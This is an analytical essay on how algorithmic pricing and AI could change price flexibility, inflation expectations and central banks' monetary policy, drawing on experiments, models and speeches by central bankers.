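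The closest experimental evidence is Huber (2011), *Frequency of price increases and perceived inflation*. Participants went on simulated shopping trips in which total spending rose by the same amount, but either most products or only a minority became more expensive. Those who saw more price increases perceived higher inflation, although they judged the increases on individual products correctly. Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations, such as the time participants spent looking at the products. The results support only half of the argument, because Huber varied how many prices rose and did not test prices that rise and fall around a stable average.

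Mesquita (2025), in *Sectoral Price Salience and Price Flexibility*, also linked frequent price changes to expectations, using American survey data. Households' inflation forecasts followed a sector's past inflation more closely if its prices changed more often, and the sector's share of spending and its volatility did not explain the pattern. The correlation between forecasts and past inflation was about 0.09 higher in sectors where the monthly frequency of price changes was 20 percentage points higher. Sectors such as petrol and medical care differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show that people would pay more attention to a sector if its prices began to change more often. Closer attention does not necessarily raise expectations, since petrol prices also fall.

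### The Bank of England survey

The Bank of England asked households in its Inflation Attitudes Survey how firms' use of technology to set prices dynamically would affect what they personally paid in the coming years. Forty-four percent expected to pay more, 29 percent about the same and 8 percent less. The rest were unsure.

Lombardelli and Patel infer from this that volatile prices make people think prices are higher on average, which may raise their inflation expectations later. The answers don't support that much. The question was about a pricing practice that many people distrust, so respondents could have answered from headlines without having experienced volatile prices. We also can't tell from their answers how much more they expected to pay, or whether they expected one increase or continuing inflation. Respondents may also be right that prices are higher, since the evidence on German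 petrol stations suggests that algorithms can raise prices where competition is weak. A better test would compare the expectations of households whose local shops had begun to change prices often with those of similar households whose shops had not.

The survey's regular questions cannot isolate the effect either. In May 2026 the median respondent thought inflation was 5 percent and expected 4 percent over the next year (Bank of England, 2026), up from 3.2 percent in February. Pricing software does not spread fast enough to explain a rise of that size in three months.

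However, expecting prices to rise can lead people to perceive increases that did not happen. In an experiment reported in *The influence of price trend expectations on price trend perceptions* (2005), participants compared a restaurant menu in German marks with one in euros. Those led to expect higher prices perceived an increase even when the average price was the same, while those led to expect stable prices underestimated a real increase. The 44 percent might therefore notice rises and overlook falls when a shop installs electronic labels.

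Economists disagree about how much perceptions of past inflation affect expectations of future inflation. A research review by the German institute NIM cites an experiment with the Bundesbank's household panel in which these perceptions changed expectations. It also cites American survey evidence that only about 10 percent of expectations come from regular updating, for example after recent purchases. If most people update so rarely, a few months of volatile grocery prices would matter less than a long period of volatility.

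### Why rail fares may be different

Lombardelli and Patel's counterexample is rail travel. Passengers know that trains cost more at peak times and that the higher fare is temporary, so their expectations can stay anchored, meaning that they hardly move when prices fluctuate. Lombardelli and Patel give no data on passengers' expectations, but the argument is plausible because a commuter can compare this morning's peak fare with yesterday's and see that it has not changed.

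Prices set by an algorithm are harder to learn from. If a supermarket changes the price of coffee whenever a rival does, shoppers have no schedule of changes to check and may not know whether a price of £5 will last. The shop could help by showing the usual price or the past month's average beside the current price.

Simpler information seems to influence people more. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026), in *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, gave 1,036 Americans professional inflation forecasts in simpler or more complex forms. Participants changed their expectations less when the forecast was more complex. The experiment took place in June 2020, when inflation was low, and it tested forecasts instead of shop prices. But it suggests that showing a product's usual price on the label would steady expectations more than explaining how the algorithm works.

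## What central banks would do differently

If software makes hotel rates and grocery prices volatile, a central bank has to decide how much weight to give them. That decision affects which prices it tries to stabilise, how much lost output it accepts to do so, and whether it reacts to a rise in costs or waits for it to pass.

### Which prices to stabilise

Most central banks promise to keep a broad index of consumer prices rising at about 2 percent a year. In 2018 Gorodnichenko set out two reasons for giving more weight to sticky prices, the ones that change least. A firm that expects to keep its price for a year has to think about its costs over the whole year, so sticky prices contain more information about future inflation than petrol prices do. The second reason, from a 2001 paper by the economist Kosuke Aoki, is that sticky prices cause most of the harm in standard models, because firms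 with the same costs end up charging different amounts when only some have repriced.

Suppose households spend 20 percent of their money on products whose prices change every day, and the rest on things like haircuts, whose prices are sticky, meaning they change rarely. A rise in fuel costs pushes the flexible prices up by 10 percent, which raises the overall index by 2 percent. To reverse this, the central bank would have to weaken spending until the sticky prices had fallen by about 2.5 percent. If 8.5 percent of them change each month, about a third would still be the same after a year, and some barbers would be charging more than others for the same haircut. A central bank that stabilised only the sticky prices could leave interest rates alone, because the flexible prices would rise once and stop.

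Some economists have turned this idea into price indices. Stefano Eusepi and co-authors proposed one in 2011 that weights each sector by how sticky its prices are, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes a consumer price index of sticky prices. The Bank of England's core measure of services inflation does much the same thing more simply, by leaving out hotels and air fares.

Pricing software would force central banks to keep revising these measures. An index might weight each product by its share of spending multiplied by how long its price lasts. If hotels make up 2 percent of spending and other prices last about 11 months, the weight of hotels in Britain would have been 1.1 percent in 2005 and would be 0.1 percent now. If prices in many sectors became similarly short-lived, the index would cover less and less of what people buy. Gorodnichenko imagined core inflation eventually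 excluding Amazon as well as food and energy.

The case against targeting only sticky prices is that households pay flexible prices too, and food prices in particular shape what they expect inflation to be. Flexible prices can also give the earliest warning of broader inflation. Cotton and Garga found that after 2020 a rise in flexible prices lasted longer than before and spread to sticky ones, so a central bank that watched only sticky prices would have reacted late. It seems best to keep the target on the broad index and use sticky prices to judge how much of a change in inflation will last. Most central banks already use core inflation this way, so pricing software would change what goes into the core measure more than it would change policy.

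### How much to weigh inflation against output

Gorodnichenko also advised central banks to care less about inflation and more about swings in output as prices become more flexible, because faster repricing leaves fewer firms with outdated prices. Karadi, Nakov and colleagues (2024), in *Strike while the Iron is Hot*, point out that in the textbook model with Calvo pricing, more flexible prices make no difference to what the central bank should do.

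In that model the central bank tries to keep the following sum as small as possible:

*π*² + *ω* × *y*², where *ω* = *κ* / *ε*

Here *π* is inflation, *y* is the output gap and *κ* is the slope of the Phillips curve. The last term, *ε*, is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it charges 1 percent more than its rivals. After a rise in costs, the best policy is to let output fall until

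*y* = −(*κ* / *ω*) × *π* = −*ε* × *π*

The slope cancels out because, when prices are more flexible, the bank puts more weight on lost output, but each point of lost output also lowers inflation by more. If *ε* is 6, the bank should let output fall 1.5 percent below normal for every percentage point that annual inflation is above target, however often firms change their prices.

The results of following this rule do change. The table shows the effect of a cost shock that would add one percentage point to annual inflation for one quarter if the bank did nothing.

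| Slope *κ* | Annual inflation above target | Output below normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025, before a quarter of spending speeds up | 0.87 points | 1.3% |
| 0.030, afterwards | 0.85 points | 1.3% |
| 0.200, if every firm repriced like large American retailers in 2014–17 | 0.45 points | 0.7% |

The increase in the Phillips curve's slope that looks realistic for now would make little difference to a central bank. If every firm changed its prices as often as the large retailers do, both inflation and output would be much steadier.

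The slope cancels out only if the bank takes its weights on inflation and output from the model. The Federal Reserve has a legal duty to pursue both stable prices and high employment. If it kept the same weight on output as prices became more flexible, it should fight inflation harder, contrary to Gorodnichenko's advice, because fewer jobs would be lost for each point of lower inflation.

The model also includes only one kind of harm. Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in her speech *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* that the recent inflation surge hurt people on low incomes and without real assets, such as property, the most. Pricing software would not protect them, because their wages would still lag behind prices. Central banks therefore have good reason not to care much less about inflation, whatever happens to the spread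 of prices between shops.

### Recessions when interest rates are near zero

Since flexible prices can deepen a slump when the policy rate is stuck near zero, Gorodnichenko concluded that central banks should fight recessions more aggressively. That would mean cutting rates early, before they get close to zero.

A central bank could also give itself more room to cut interest rates by aiming for higher inflation. With a target of 3 percent instead of 2, normal interest rates would be about a percentage point higher, so the bank could cut them by about a point more. Karadi and colleagues note that earlier research found a higher best average rate of inflation when firms choose when to reprice than in the Calvo model. When firms can choose, those with badly outdated prices correct them first, so steady inflation does less damage. In their own model, however, the best average rate is still close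 to zero.

Central banks have become less willing to let inflation run above target. After 2020 the Federal Reserve had a policy of doing so for a while to make up for earlier shortfalls. Schnabel said that the Fed has since moved away from that policy, and that the ECB's latest strategy statement no longer highlights a willingness to let inflation overshoot. In her view, the inflation surge has made people's expectations more fragile, so raising the target now might convince them that the central bank would raise it again.

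The problem is also less pressing than it was in 2018, because policy rates are now well above zero. AI could keep them there by raising the natural rate of interest, the real rate at which saving matches investment and the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Hartmann and Maver (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Monetary Policy*, explain that faster productivity growth should raise this rate, while greater inequality would lower it because rich households save more of their income. If the natural rate rose by a percentage point, the extra room to cut rates would probably matter more than the additional half a percent of output that might be lost to faster repricing in a long slump.

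Gorodnichenko was also concerned about regional recessions. If Detroit has a slump, Amazon is unlikely to offer its residents a discount, so a city where everyone shops at national chains cannot rely on lower prices to support spending. One remedy he raised was for central banks to tailor their messages to particular regions or industries, as advertisers do, so that people in a depressed area expect lower real interest rates. This seems hard to do, because a central bank that made different promises to different places would soon have to explain the difference to everyone.

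### Whether to wait for a shock to pass

Central bankers "look through" a price rise when they leave interest rates unchanged and wait for it to pass. The usual argument is that a higher rate takes a year or more to have its full effect, by which time a temporary shock has gone.

Fast repricing strengthens this argument. In the earlier example of kettle costs, when 30 percent of shops repriced each month, nearly all of the inflation came in the first year. A central bank that raised its rate on the day of the shock would see most of the effect after that inflation was over.

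But workers would also see the whole price increase sooner and might ask for a matching pay rise at the next pay round, which is the main reason for acting early. In June 2026 the ECB raised rates for the first time in nearly three years to stop higher fuel costs caused by the Iran war from spreading to other prices, as Reuters reported in the Miami Herald (2026). The ECB expected inflation to stay above its target for a year. Philip Lane, its chief economist, said the ECB would stay "proactive" even though a deal between the United States and Iran had brought energy prices down.

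In theory, the best monetary policy depends on why prices are sticky. *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (Caratelli and Halperin, 2025) compares the Calvo model with a menu-cost model. Suppose an economy has five equal sectors, and one of them, television manufacturing, cuts its costs by 20 percent. Televisions should then become 20 percent cheaper relative to everything else. The central bank can allow this by holding either wages or the overall price level steady. The table uses round numbers and adds percentages without compounding.

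| | Wages held steady | Price level held steady |
|---|---|---|
| Television prices | −20% | −16% |
| Prices in the other four sectors | 0% | +4% |
| Overall price level | −4% | 0% |
| Sectors that pay to change prices | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of squared price changes | 400 | 320 |

In the Calvo model, some firms in each sector cannot reprice, and the harm grows with the square of the gap between their prices and everyone else's. In an example with five sectors, a small price change in every sector does less harm (320) than one large change in a single sector (400), so the central bank should hold the price level steady. This is the textbook justification for strict inflation targeting. In the menu-cost model, a firm pays the same fee for a small change as for a large one, so making the other four sectors reprice is wasteful. The central bank should instead let the price level fall when one sector's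 costs fall and rise when they rise.

Caratelli and Halperin fitted a larger model to American data from 1984 to 2019. In that model, moving from an inflation target to a wage target benefits households as much as a permanent 0.32 percent increase in consumption.

Karadi and colleagues also use a menu-cost model, but they recommend responding more than proportionally to large cost shocks, because lowering inflation reduces output less when inflation is high. At low inflation, their model behaves much like the Calvo model. At 10 percent inflation, the Phillips curve is about 4.6 times as steep, and the best policy raises the ten-year real interest rate by 0.75 percentage points more than in the Calvo model. They calculate that such a policy would have cut peak inflation in a surge like that of 2021–23 by at least 4 percentage points, with only a mild loss of output.

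That figure is probably too optimistic, because the simulations assume that everyone knows how a shock will develop once it has arrived. In 2021 central banks did not know how large the shocks were or how long they would last, and many expected them to fade.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to because they study different shocks. Caratelli and Halperin study a change in productivity in one sector, while Karadi and colleagues study a shock that raises every firm's prices relative to its costs. Both agree that the central bank should keep prices stable when productivity changes equally in every sector. The hard cases are shocks such as oil, which begin in one sector and soon affect costs in many others. Karadi and colleagues include oil shocks among those their economy-wide shock represents. A central bank that followed both papers would wait out a tariff on televisions and react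 strongly to a large rise in energy costs.

### When repricing costs almost nothing

Cheaper repricing should at first strengthen the case for reacting hard to large shocks, because it strengthens the inflation accelerator. This stops being true once nearly all prices change every quarter regardless of inflation. If all firms repriced as often as hotels do, the Phillips curve would be steep at any rate of inflation, and the central bank would gain nothing by responding differently to a surge in inflation.

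The saving on menu costs that Caratelli and Halperin describe would also shrink. They matched their model to studies in which firms spent between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of revenue on changing prices, and software can remove much of that cost. But their definition of a menu cost includes customers' dislike of price changes as well as the work of choosing a price and replacing the label. Firms whose main cost of changing prices is dealing with customers, like the manufacturer that Zbaracki and colleagues studied, would still prefer a central bank that did not make them reprice unnecessarily.

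The textbook case for inflation targeting would weaken too. In the Calvo model, inflation does harm because firms reprice at different times, which leaves similar firms charging different prices. If every firm repriced at once, those differences would disappear, and the model would no longer give a reason to hold the price level steady.

If pricing software made prices more flexible, sticky wages would matter most, and they favour looking through productivity shocks, which means letting prices change in response. Caratelli and Halperin cite a 2000 study by Christopher Erceg, Dale Henderson and Andrew Levin, which finds that the best policy with sticky wages is to stabilise wages and let prices move. Other models reach similar conclusions by assuming that debts are fixed in money terms or that people have incomplete information about the economy. In all of these models, prices should rise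 when a productivity shock lowers output and fall when one raises it. The main exception is the sticky-price model, which would describe the economy less accurately if pricing software spread.

But a wage target would be hard to run. Average pay rises when a recession removes low-paid jobs, even if nobody gets a raise. People also know the prices they pay far better than they know the average wage. A central bank could get most of the benefit by keeping its inflation target, waiting out price changes that come from one sector, and raising rates when wages start to follow.

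### AI's other effects on inflation

Algorithmic pricing is only one way in which AI can change how inflation responds to the economy. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, extends the usual formula for the response of inflation to firms' costs:

*λ* = [(1 − *θ*)(1 − *βθ*) / *θ*] × (1 − Ω) × Θ

The part in square brackets is the earlier formula, in which *θ* is the share of prices that stay unchanged in a quarter. Ω measures how closely firms follow their rivals' prices. The last term, Θ, is smaller when a boom raises all firms' costs together, because each firm then has less need to change its price relative to the others.

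Pricing software lowers *θ* but may raise Ω. Suppose faster repricing raises the bracketed part from 0.125 to 0.149, as in the earlier example of a mixed economy, and Ω rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because more sellers use programs that track each other's prices. Then *λ* falls slightly, and the Phillips curve does not steepen. Lenzu also expects better forecasting of sales and stock to let firms meet higher demand with smaller cost increases, which would flatten the curve further. He regards the net effect as ambiguous.

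Several other effects change inflation directly:

- **Investment.** By the third quarter of 2025, capital spending by five large American technology companies was growing by more than 65 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for the other companies in the S&P 500 share index. Lenzu reports that AI-related spending added at least one percentage point to American economic growth. It raises demand now, while the extra output comes later.
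- **Energy.** Data centres need electricity, and Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, cites an IMF estimate that AI could raise American electricity prices by 8.6 percent by 2030.
- **Wages.** Higher productivity should raise pay, but workers who fear that a machine could replace them may settle for less. Hartmann and Maver see both effects as possible.
- **Market power.** Lenzu warns that firms seem to use AI more for marketing and customer service than for production. Their sales per worker may then rise because they charge more, and a central bank could mistake this for efficiency.

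Productivity gains could eventually outweigh the other effects, but estimates of their size differ enormously. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) lists forecasts from a total gain of 0.66 percent over ten years to as much as 3.4 percentage points a year. The low estimates look increasingly cautious because they predate the most recent advances in AI. If annual productivity growth rose by one percentage point and wage growth did not increase, labour costs per unit of output would grow one point more slowly. That is about six times the 0.17 points a year that algorithms might add to inflation, according to the earlier estimate.

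AI could also cause unemployment that lower interest rates do little to reduce. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell whether displaced workers are moving to new jobs, which rate cuts can help with, or have lost work for good. A rate cut raises spending across the economy, so using one to help workers in a single automated industry would add to inflation in the others.

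### The inference-cost Phillips curve

Running a trained AI model to answer requests, called inference, requires spending on chips and electricity. *The Economics of AI Inference* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) proposes adding this cost to the Phillips curve and raising interest rates when it increases. The idea is reasonable because firms that rely on AI services have to cover their cost, but the paper's numbers are too inconsistent to use.

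In the proposed formula, the response of inflation to inference costs equals the average share of AI in firms' costs, set at 0.18, multiplied by the slope of the curve. The paper's values give a slope of 0.084, so the response should be about 0.015. The estimate from American data is 0.087, almost six times as large, while another regression in the same paper implies about 0.0007. The estimated response to inference costs is also twice the response to the output gap, which would require AI to account for more than 100 percent of firms' costs.

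Lundstrom-Imanov assumes that pricing programs ignore unexpected changes in demand and follow costs closely, which makes inflation in the model less sensitive to demand. Much real pricing software does the reverse, including the programs hotels use. The model also fixes the share of firms that reprice at a quarter each month, more than twice the American figure excluding sales, so it cannot show what happens when software makes prices more flexible. At most, it suggests that central banks should find out how large inference costs are for ordinary firms.

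### What central bankers have said

In public, central bankers have mostly debated whether AI will raise or lower inflation. Lenzu quotes an article from November 2025 in which Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, agreed that it could be one over time but warned that investment might push prices up first. According to the research firm MacroMicro, the minutes of the Fed's June 2026 meeting linked AI demand to higher prices for technology products and electricity.

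Schnabel also thinks that AI is more likely to raise inflation in the short run. In the 1990s, the Fed chair Alan Greenspan correctly bet that computers were raising productivity before the statistics showed it. Schnabel warned against repeating that bet now, because productivity growth in the euro area is still weak and a mistake would damage credibility more after the recent inflation surge. She added that if AI did raise the natural rate, leaving the policy rate unchanged would loosen policy. Lane was less definite, saying in July that the effect would depend on how quickly households spent their expected gains, how much investment AI needed and who received the income.

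Much less of the debate concerns how often firms change their prices.

| Who | What they have said about price flexibility |
|---|---|
| Macklem, Bank of Canada, 2024 | Digitally intensive firms change prices more often, so the Phillips curve might be steeper |
| Lombardelli and Patel, Bank of England, 2026 | The theory is sound, but there is little sign of an effect so far |
| San Francisco Fed economists, May 2026 | More AI pricing would strengthen the effect of rate surprises on inflation |
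| Lenzu, New York Fed, March 2026 | Faster repricing steepens the curve, but other effects of AI may flatten it |
| Schnabel, ECB, March 2026 | Firms repriced more often in the surge; she did not mention algorithms |
| Lane, ECB, July 2026 | Nothing |

The San Francisco and New York economists were giving their own views, so the Fed has no official position. Lane did not mention pricing algorithms in July, partly because he was discussing where interest rates should be, while price flexibility mainly affects what a change in rates does. His March speech did mention them, but only at banks, which may be able to use them to charge borrowers more.

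Price flexibility also affects the forecasts. In a footnote, Schnabel observed that sticky prices and wages would delay the fall in inflation even if AI cut firms' costs immediately. Pricing software could shorten that delay, but it would also let firms pass on rising costs faster. A retailer could pass on a higher electricity bill within weeks, while the savings from AI would arrive only as fast as firms learned to use it.
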